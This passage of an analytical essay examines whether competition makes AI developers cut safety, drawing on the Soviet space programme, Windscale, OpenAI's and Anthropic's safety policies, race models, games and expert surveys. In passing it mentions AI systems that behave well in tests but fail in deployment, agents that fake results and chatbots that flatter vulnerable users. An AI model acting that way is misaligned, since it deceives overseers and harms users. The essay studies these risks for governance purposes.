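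During the October heating, the operators had no detailed instructions, and their thermometers were not placed to measure the hottest parts of the reactor. They thought the graphite was cooling too soon and heated it again. An inquiry led by William Penney, the head of Britain's bomb programme, concluded that this second heating had probably burst a uranium cartridge, though it could not rule out a lithium one. The demand for tritium made the reactor more dangerous, but it may not have started the fire.

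The fire spread radioactive iodine over the countryside, and officials banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. The contamination would have been worse without the filters on the reactor's chimneys. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on these during construction, although they caused delay and colleagues called them "Cockcroft's follies". The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld Penney's full report, partly because he feared it would put the Americans off. The report became public in 1988.

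### How much the race explains

Race pressure mattered most when a rival's plan determined the launch date, as it did for Voskhod. Pressure by itself did not make people reckless, since Korolev and NASA both delayed their first crewed flights to run more tests. A programme can also ignore warnings without a foreign rival. In 1986 NASA was not racing anyone, but it was under pressure to keep to a busy schedule. It launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers had warned that the cold might damage its seals, and seven people died.

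Tight budgets and internal rivalry made the pressure of the race more dangerous in the Soviet programme. For 1964, Korolev's bureau planned to spend 80 million roubles on building the first Soyuz spacecraft, but the government had committed only 30 million, while Chelomey was receiving money for a separate Moon project. Some of Siddiqi's sources came from Korolev's bureau and had reason to blame Chelomey, and Chelomey's own deputies gave a different account. But both sides describe a system in which a designer could lose years of work when a patron changed his mind. This gave designers a strong reason to promise early results.

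Secrecy did the most harm after accidents and when people had doubts. Siddiqi lists three deeper causes of Komarov's death: the long gap since the last flight, the coming anniversaries, and a system that discouraged dissent. He suggests the third may have been the most important. This seems right, because the first two explain why leaders wanted a launch, while the third explains why they went ahead after three failed test flights.

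These cases, like Glaser's famous arms races, probably overstate how often races end badly. But some of the successes were lucky. Both Voskhod crews came home, for example, so a programme that judged safety only by deaths would have learned nothing from either flight.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI developers is to decide, before a deadline approaches, which tests a system must pass. With a national holiday weeks away, Mishin asked people who had spent years on Soyuz whether it was ready. Under a fixed rule, they would have had to rely less on their own judgement. An AI company could set such a rule for its releases and let people with no stake in the release date decide whether a system has met it, as with the decision to end a sprint.

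NASA's public schedule gave Korolev dates to beat, and an AI company that announces a release date may do the same for its rivals. A pause by one competitor doesn't necessarily calm the others. Soviet officials kept pushing for launches while NASA paused after the Apollo fire. A company or country that slows down should therefore seek some commitment from its rivals in return.

Shortage of money is a weaker parallel, because the leading AI companies can raise far more than Korolev could. They have less excuse for skipping a test because of its cost, but they still have to divide computing power and skilled staff between safety and new products. Their employees can also resign and speak publicly, within the limits of their contracts, while Soviet engineers could not even publish their names.

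The largest difference between spacecraft and AI systems is in testing. A spacecraft can be tested without a crew, and a failed parachute is obvious within minutes. A dangerous AI system might behave well in tests and fail only after millions of people are using it. If developers lost control of a superintelligence, they might have no chance to redesign it. The harm could also reach people who never agreed to the risk, as it did around Windscale.

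## Whether AI developers have cut safety under competition

Unlike Mishin's bureau, several AI companies have written down in advance which precautions a dangerous system needs. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since changed their policies to account for careless rivals. These changes are only indirect evidence that competition makes companies cut safety, because a company can weaken its promises without changing its safeguards. It can also rush its tests while keeping every promise.

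### OpenAI's rule about careless rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High", for example by helping people make biological weapons, needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. But if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the provision as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it.

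The reasoning makes some sense for misuse, since strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because one company's careless system does not make another's less dangerous. Yet the provision covers every capability the framework tracks, including AI's ability to improve itself.

The promise to stay ahead of the rival is also weak on its own. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 45% and still keep that promise. The real protection is the limit on overall risk, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that limit. Changes by several companies could also add up, even if each seemed too small to matter. If three companies in turn each raised the overall risk by 3%, it would end up about 9% higher.

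Because OpenAI must announce any such change, using the provision would leave a public record. But under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers are also to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival might therefore influence an ordinary release decision without any announcement.

OpenAI's updated risk framework came out shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The race models predict shorter reviews. But OpenAI also uses automated tests, which can take less time without checking less, so the number of days is a poor measure of care. It would be more useful to know which tests, if any, OpenAI dropped and whether its staff still had time to fix the problems they found.

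### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

Anthropic used to promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not build those safeguards in time. It dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed its policy because of what it expected its rivals to do, and in a trust dilemma such an expectation is enough to start a race.

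The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much more permissive. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar rule six months later.

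Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict requirements and could relax them if its rivals were careless. Under the new one, it starts with looser requirements and tightens them in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it is safe to proceed or it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will do the same, delaying if necessary.

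Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most corner-cutting. The second promise is also hard to trigger. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors, all of them careful, and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 33% chance of getting that evidence about all five.

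Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to ease its safety restrictions reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its fuller explanation. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that was not enough to show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials might have shown more, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some precautions it expected to need later may be impossible for any single company to take. For instance,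 the research organisation RAND describes its strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Competition probably contributed to the decision. A company with no rivals would have faced the same poor tests and the same impossible standard, but it could have waited for better ones without falling behind. It is hard to tell from the company's own account how much competition mattered, because blaming competitors is more comfortable than admitting to wanting profit.

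The change has not lowered Anthropic's existing safeguards. The company still promises to maintain, at what it calls reasonable cost, the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025. But it weakened its plans for more capable models. For example, protection against theft by the most capable states is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also withdrew a promise that, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, it would argue in writing that the risks were acceptable. These are the terms of version 3.0, and Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

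In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced a pause. Competition strengthens this temptation, since a company that pauses loses more when rivals are close.

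Anthropic replaced the commitment with a promise to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for going ahead. But a company that writes its own risk reports is similarly tempted to play down what it finds. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

### An outside comparison of the companies

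*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, gave seven AI companies in summer 2025. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and Zhipu and DeepSeek scored zero. Competition could explain the low grades, but so could the fact that nobody yet knows how to control such systems.

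Scores also differed between companies, with Anthropic at 1.0, Google DeepMind at 0.77 and Elon Musk's xAI at 0.23. All of them face competition, so its presence alone cannot explain these gaps, but it could contribute to them if it affects companies unequally. A company that is behind may feel more pressure to skip precautions, as the laggard does in some of Roussel and colleagues' cases. But seven companies are far too few to test this idea, and the grades cover plans and research, not what a company did before a particular release.

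### Simulated races

Researchers have also watched people play competing developers in a game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two political actions and divides its research effort among technologies, including safety, and it can keep these choices secret. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helps determine whether the AI is safe.

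The company teams often told governments how important safety was and then neglected it. Many ignored it until the end of the game or tried to get governments to pay for it. Facilitators explicitly offered almost every team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait, but no team delayed because of safety concerns. Players sometimes paused earlier, before anyone had AGI, and those games tended to end better. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader.

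The refusal to wait is striking because many of the players knew the risks well. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is common. Real executives might be less worried than these players were.

But it is easy to be reckless in a game, because nobody dies if the dice go badly and a team that waits on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit. Some players may just have wanted to see how the story ended. The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the rules partly caused the racing.

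The evidence about what happened is limited too. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most importantly, every session had rival teams. To find out whether rivalry made the players reckless, researchers would need to run the same game with a single developer and see whether it waited.

### What experts expect

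For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years up to 2030.

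One of the risks was that competition would lead companies or states to release unsafe AI. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations did nothing new, and a 7% chance if they took practical, affordable precautions. This risk tied with two others for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. The drop to 7% was among the largest in the study, which may mean the experts think the problem is fairly easy to reduce. Saeri and colleagues caution that high ratings also had more room to fall.

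In these estimates, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a financial crash could qualify. The experts mostly rated only risks in their own field, and people who study a danger may think it more likely than others do. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

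The study shows that many informed people find it believable that competition causes carelessness and expect this to matter soon. It cannot show that they are right, because the definition the experts read already stated that racing makes unsafe releases more likely.

### Why competition might reward safety

Competition can also make companies more careful. Customers may leave a company whose agents cheat or leak their data, courts may make it pay for accidents, and a scandal may bring stricter laws. One expert in the Delphi study argued that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the public backlash. The same expert suggested that developers could jointly own an insurer that would set minimum standards and police its members. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated AI developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to most of the risks,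 which they attribute to liability, reputational damage and regulation.

Companies have copied each other's precautions as well as products. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first, and that some companies now use filters against biological weapons similar to its own. In its new policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival uses, if it could do so at a similar cost. This is the opposite of a race to the bottom, at least while companies can afford the safeguards.

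However, customers reward only the safety they can see. A business will notice if an agent fakes its results, but it can't easily tell whether a model would help someone else build a weapon. Some customers may even prefer a less safe product. One of the experts blamed competition for chatbots that keep people talking by telling them what they want to hear, which can be dangerous for someone who is suicidal.

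Liability works poorly for the largest accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm, and a precaution that costs $5 billion would halve that chance. The precaution would save society $10 billion on average, so it is worth its cost. But it would save the company only $2.5 billion, because the company can lose no more than $500 billion. A company that cared only about its owners would skip the precaution even if courts worked perfectly and it had no competitors.

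Competition is therefore likely to help prevent frequent, visible failures, but to do little against rare disasters or make them more likely. Anthropic's record so far roughly fits this pattern. It kept the safeguards it could afford and gave up promises about more expensive ones. But the pattern would look much the same if companies were simply reluctant to spend money on dangers that had not yet hurt anyone.

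### What would separate competition from other causes

The most useful data would show how each company's testing changes when pressure from rivals changes. Suppose a company usually tests a new model for 40 days but takes only 25 when a rival is about to release one. If a second company with no close rival still takes 40 days over the same period, competition is the likely reason. If its tests also shrink to 25 days, better automation is more likely.

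A rival's unexpected release is especially informative because a company could not have planned its tests around it. If an American company did not expect DeepSeek to release R1 in January 2025, researchers could compare the tests it already had under way with its plans from a week earlier. They would need to know which tests the company cancelled, which known faults it left in the released model, and whether it moved the release date. They would also need to count delayed and cancelled releases, since looking only at hurried ones would make competition seem more harmful than it is.

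Another comparison is between the models a company sells and similar models it uses only internally. If it tests the internal models as thoroughly as the ones it sells, the rush to win customers is probably not limiting its testing, although the rush to do research still could be.

AI companies hold nearly all of the information about whether competition has led them to cut safety. Anthropic's policy already requires, in some cases, an outside reviewer with access to a largely unredacted risk report. Such a reviewer could also ask for the testing schedules and the messages in which managers set the release date.

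## Whether a clear lead makes a race safer

Many people who want the United States to win the AI race, including Aschenbrenner, expect a clear lead to make the country more careful, as a lead does for the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Critics reply that a country must race to get such a lead, and that the rival it leaves behind may take wild risks to catch up. Rendall and colleagues warn that those prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. Both sides could be right, because a lead could make the leader more careful while pushing the laggard to take more risks.

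### When a laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that compete to deploy a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level each round. A state at level 3 can deploy the technology without risk. A state at level 2 can wait, deploy a cautious version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state at level 1 can only wait or deploy a weak version that it barely understands. An attempt to deploy the technology can win the race, achieve nothing, or cause a disaster that lowers both states' payoffs by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, its enmity, which is between 0 and 1.

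Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, and each has a 1% chance per round of moving up. The laggard's version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and only a 3% chance of winning. The leader's cautious version has a 1% chance of disaster and a 13% chance of winning. These settings match one of the paper's examples, and the safest stable outcomes are as follows:

| Enmity | What the laggard does | Chance of disaster with one state behind | Chance of disaster if both are at level 2 |
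|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | Deploys | 41% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.9, losing is almost as bad as a disaster. A laggard that waits will almost certainly lose, so it accepts very poor odds instead. If it catches up, it can use the cautious version, which is then both safer and more likely to win.

Stafford and colleagues find that a close race is safer than an uneven one when enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of working. If either condition fails, the laggard waits, and the danger usually rises when it catches up. A laggard with no realistic chance is therefore the least dangerous, and it may become more reckless as its prospects improve. The pattern also holds with three states. A three-way tie is safest when enmity and the laggards' chances are both high, and a single leader is safest when both are low. At intermediate levels, two leaders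 and one laggard can be safest.

The danger also depends on the trade-off between safety and performance. In another of the paper's examples, one state again starts behind. Enmity is 0.3, each state has a 25% chance per round of moving up a level, and the cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster.

| Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
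|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 17% |
| 18% | The leader is cautious and the laggard waits, but both deploy the most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
| 25% | Both wait, and are cautious if they draw level | 4% |

Researchers who cut the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 16% would make a disaster about four times as likely, because both states would start using that version. Cutting the risk to 6% would still leave the overall chance of disaster above 6%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, but they do not conclude that safety research is harmful. When enmity is high, states may already be using their most dangerous versions, and making those safer lowers the chance of disaster. But they suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a small improvement until they can offer a large one.

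This finding depends on states knowing how dangerous each version is. AI developers do not know this, so a developer that already thinks its system is safe may not change its plans when the system becomes slightly safer.

### What rivals know about each other

In that model, both states can see who is ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, compare races in which capabilities are unknown to everyone, known only to their owners, or public. Armstrong and colleagues made the same comparison, but in their model the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and the race's decisiveness, *m*, sets how much performance matters. If a state's performance is ahead by *d*, its odds of winning are *e* to the power *md* (*e* is about 2.718). A lead of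 0.1 gives it a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and an 88% chance when *m* is 20. States generally take more risks when *m* is high, because the same cut in safety then improves their odds more.

When everyone's capabilities are made public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, because cutting safety would change little, but states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. A race in which states do not know their own capability is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own.

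A state that overestimates its rival may think a comfortable lead is a narrow one. When the slightest edge decides the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that thinks its lead is half its true size may take only half the care it would take if it knew the true size. A laggard that overestimates the leader thinks the race is less close, so it takes more care in this version of the model. Overestimating a rival therefore does the most harm when the leader does it.

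Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile gap as an example, but that scare led to a larger and faster buildup rather than less care with each missile. They also treat Sputnik as a case where public knowledge of a close race intensified it, although the launch surprised voters more than it surprised Eisenhower's officials.

Races probably become more decisive near the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans understood the problem well enough to forecast when they would finish. If AI follows the same pattern, openness about capabilities would be safest early on and could become dangerous later. This is hard to apply because nobody knows how close AI developers are to superintelligence, or whether the contest has an end.

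In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests can also cause one, both states take less care, because each state's caution partly benefits its rival. Restraint then protects the leader less, since a careless rival can still harm everyone.

### How hard leaders and laggards work

In both models, luck determines how capable each state is. In other models, competitors choose how hard to work. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly, where each firm's position is the number of innovations by which it leads or trails. A firm that is well ahead invests to make its lead last, and a firm that is behind invests to win the lead back. Competition is therefore not generally fiercest when the firms are closest, and a large lead can make the leader invest more.

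In an experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), randomly paired players in a simulated patent race worked hardest on average when they were tied. In *Two Ways to the Top*, a theoretical model, firms also work hardest when the gap is small, but a firm that falls far enough behind switches to an unconventional method that may let it overtake the leader. If that method becomes cheaper, followers work harder when they are far behind and less hard when they are close behind.

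None of these results measures safety directly, and a competitor that works harder isn't necessarily less careful. But they show that a competitor far behind the leader might put less effort into ordinary research and still be tempted to try something reckless.

### An experiment with paired players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave when they are ahead or behind. It paired 338 people, recruited online, as rival technology companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end.

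In each round, two safe companies earned 1 point each, and two unsafe companies earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 points and the safe one earned 0.6. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split them. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

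The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, and that people who liked gambling would be less safe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han also found that, for a player who was level with a rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. If both had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That second result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates point the other way, with each step ahead raising the odds by almost a fifth. The evidence that people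 copy an unsafe rival is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

Copying a rival may also have been sensible. Suppose both players make the same choice in every round of a nine-round race, and the maximum risk is 60%. Their average earnings are then roughly these:

| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is always safe** | 59 | 5 |
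| **Player is always unsafe** | 49 | 27 |

This game is a trust dilemma, so the payoffs alone gave players a reason to act unsafely when a rival did, even if they weren't afraid of falling behind.

The experiment has other limits. A setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, so the experiment could not show how people treat dangers to everyone. Every player had a rival, so it could not show whether competition made people act less safely than they would have alone. A player's position depended on earlier choices by both players, so being behind may not have caused what the player did next.

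### Giving up a lead

Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that a leader can use part of its lead for safety and still win. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any moment. The leader slows to the pace at which safety knowledge advances, while the follower keeps racing until it draws level. Both firms hold to the safe pace only after that. The leader instead gives up its whole lead, which is worthwhile only if it expects the follower to stop racing once it has caught up.

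In one of the paper's examples, a firm is slightly ahead and its capability is level with safety knowledge. If its rival will never slow down, the leader earns about 1.5% less by slowing until the rival catches up than by racing on. If the leader's capability is far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, it races on even when its rival would cooperate, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. A lead is therefore most useful for safety if the leader slows down before its capability gets far ahead of safety knowledge.

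Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. With the growth rates used earlier for this model, restraint could last only if racing carried a yearly risk of disaster of at least 5%. Suppose the firms also discount future profits at 15% a year. If the risk is 5.5%, two evenly matched firms can keep to the safe pace only if each would discover the other's cheating within about a year. At a risk of 6% they have about two years, and at 7% almost five. An outside evaluator who reports on unreleased models could therefore make restraint possible when the danger is moderate.

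More transparency does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop developing but can never restart. If a firm would learn that its rival had stopped only after a long delay, both may race until a disaster happens. Faster news can prevent this, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. When the firms trust each other only moderately, a small improvement in transparency can therefore make an early stop impossible, and a larger one can make it possible again.

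In Gan's model, firms slow down most when nobody can get ahead. If all three companies published their research immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. No company could win the prize by hurrying, and each would bear all the extra danger its own research created. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, so open models would have a weaker effect. Instant publication would also help rivals outside the agreement, and a government that feared China would probably object to it.

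Having fewer competitors is also different from having one competitor far ahead of the others. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having more firms leads to less safety, so combining firms can reduce the danger. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, but whether this makes the result more or less dangerous depends on the size of the market.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

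A leader could also give its rival a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states that can each pay for research in every round. Research may produce a useful discovery, and any discovery might turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. Research may also cause an accident that harms both states. Under the proposed pact, the laggard stops its research, and the leader passes on one older discovery whenever it makes a new one. The gap stays the same, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

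In one example, research has a payoff of −1 per round and each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per round in total. Transformative AI gives the winner a payoff of 1 per round and the loser −4. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race, because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing, because it will probably win anyway. The pact works only when the gap is exactly two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

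Higher stakes can make such a pact easier. If the penalty for losing is 1 per round instead of 4, the leader has too little to fear from a race and will not share, whatever the size of its lead. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, sometimes without any pact, but when they are worth too much, the pact fails whatever the size of the lead.

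The leader could pay the laggard money instead of sharing knowledge, but the gap between them would keep growing. Eventually the laggard could no longer return to the race, and the leader would have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. In some cases, though, money works and sharing does not.

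The pact can work even with some secrecy. If the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research, the laggard may still comply when transformative AI seems far away or accidents would do serious damage. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule.

All this weakens Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once it is clearly losing. In the Goldilocks case, a leader with an overwhelming advantage has little reason to keep its promises, and China would know it. An offer made while China could still catch up would be more believable.

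Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which traded help with civilian nuclear energy for promises not to build weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union added the offer of help after other countries, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to their draft. But some research finds that countries that receive such help are more likely to seek weapons. The two superpowers also made this bargain with weaker states, not with each other. A similar AI pact would require China to accept that the United States would reach transformative AI first, which is a much larger concession than giving up a weapon that five other countries already had.

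### Which claims about leads hold up

In the models by Armstrong, Stafford, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, lower enmity usually makes the race safer and never makes it more dangerous. No claim about how the size of the lead affects safety has such broad support. Close races are especially dangerous when small cuts in safety decide who wins, and uneven races are especially dangerous when a desperate competitor who is behind has a shortcut that might work. The experiment gives weak support to the idea that people who are behind take more risks.

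A lead makes it easier for the leader to be cautious, but does not guarantee that it will be. In Hörner's model, the leading firm invests to prolong its lead, and no team in the Intelligence Rising games delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns. In the models by Armstrong, Stafford and Emery-Xu, capability is assigned at random, which leaves out the risks a country takes to get ahead. These models therefore cannot show that racing to gain a lead is useful, though they can show that having one is.

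Chinese developers are only months behind, so China still seems able to catch up. If its leaders came to see an American victory as a catastrophe, Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that they might gamble. A wider gap could persuade them to give up or make them more desperate, and nobody knows how wide it would have to be to make them give up. Making defeat less frightening would be safer, because it would reduce the temptation to gamble however wide the gap is.

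## How belief in a race undermines cooperation

In a trust dilemma, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so talk of a race may help start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made this argument about AI early on, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. China had just published its plan to lead the world in AI, companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and the language of races was spreading beyond military debates. They treated that language as a danger separate from those of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They feared it would encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration.

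They accepted that the language partly described real changes in what companies and governments were doing, which makes the argument hard to test. If two countries believe they are racing and fail to cooperate, the cause may be either the belief or the rivalry behind it. The belief itself does harm only where it prevents a deal that would otherwise have suited both countries.

### From belief to distrust

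People who think a small lead could be decisive have a reason to hide everything, including their accidents. The Soviet Union kept secret its inquiry into the death of Vladimir Komarov on the first fatal Soyuz flight. NASA's historians still had the wrong explanation after the two countries' joint flight in 1975, when American astronauts docked with a Soyuz. *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the joint flight, says that Komarov's capsule spun and tangled the parachute lines, and that it hit the ground at 450 kilometres an hour. The main parachute had actually stuck in its container, and the speed was 144 kilometres an hour.

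When rivals keep secrets from each other, a side that believes it is in a race tends to assume the worst. In 1972, a year after three Soyuz cosmonauts died without spacesuits, Soviet delegates at a joint medical meeting took a "great interest" in Apollo suits and mentioned a request to buy several. The obvious explanation was safety. A CIA bulletin described in the National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021) acknowledged that suits might have saved the crew, but added that the Soviet Union would need such suits to land on the Moon. This motive was plausible, since the Soviet Union was still launching its N1 Moon rocket that year.

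Sometimes a government has given others good reason to be suspicious. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, American officials first claimed that the plane had been studying the weather for NASA. According to NASA's own history, the agency then had to counter the idea that its civilian programme was hiding something, while it was hoping to involve Soviet scientists in its Tiros weather satellite.

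Belief in a race also changes how a government values a deal. Suppose an exchange of safety research would be worth 4 units to country A and 6 to country B. If A counts each unit that B gains as a loss of half a unit to itself, the exchange is worth 4 − 3, or 1, and A accepts. If A counts each unit as a loss of 0.8, the exchange is worth −0.8, and A refuses. If both countries count the other's gains as equal losses, no exchange can leave both better off. The Cairo Review describes many American policymakers and think tanks as close to this view, and warns that it raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

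At home, people who favour cooperation start to look as if they are helping the rival. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a panel with two Chinese scientists. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs an advocacy group funded by Meta, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. People in China who argue for safety guardrails face a similar problem. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for them.

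Inspectors could settle some of these doubts, but a government that thinks it is in a race may take them for spies. In early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check a complete ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev would allow no more than three, because he suspected their real purpose was espionage. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer still allowed underground tests.

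Each side's reaction to all this then looks to the other like evidence that it is racing. Suppose government A will hold back as long as it thinks the chance that government B is racing is below 50%, and its initial estimate is 30%. B builds an enormous data centre. A thinks 75% of racing governments would do this, and 50% of governments that aren't racing, so it raises its estimate to 39%. B then makes its leading laboratories work in secret. A thinks 80% of racing governments would do that, and 50% of the others, so its estimate rises to just over 50% and it starts to race.

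But suppose B imposed secrecy only because A had cut off its supply of chips. A government that was not racing would then have been just as likely to impose secrecy, so A should have left its estimate at 39%. A went wrong by ignoring its own part in B's decision. This is one way the story of an AI race could become, in Transformer's words, "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

### Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon flight

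President Kennedy offered to cooperate in space before he started the race to the Moon, and he kept offering afterwards. On 25 May 1961, the day he asked Congress for a Moon landing, he told advisers to prepare options for working with the Soviet Union. Within two weeks he proposed a joint landing to Khrushchev in Vienna. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first.

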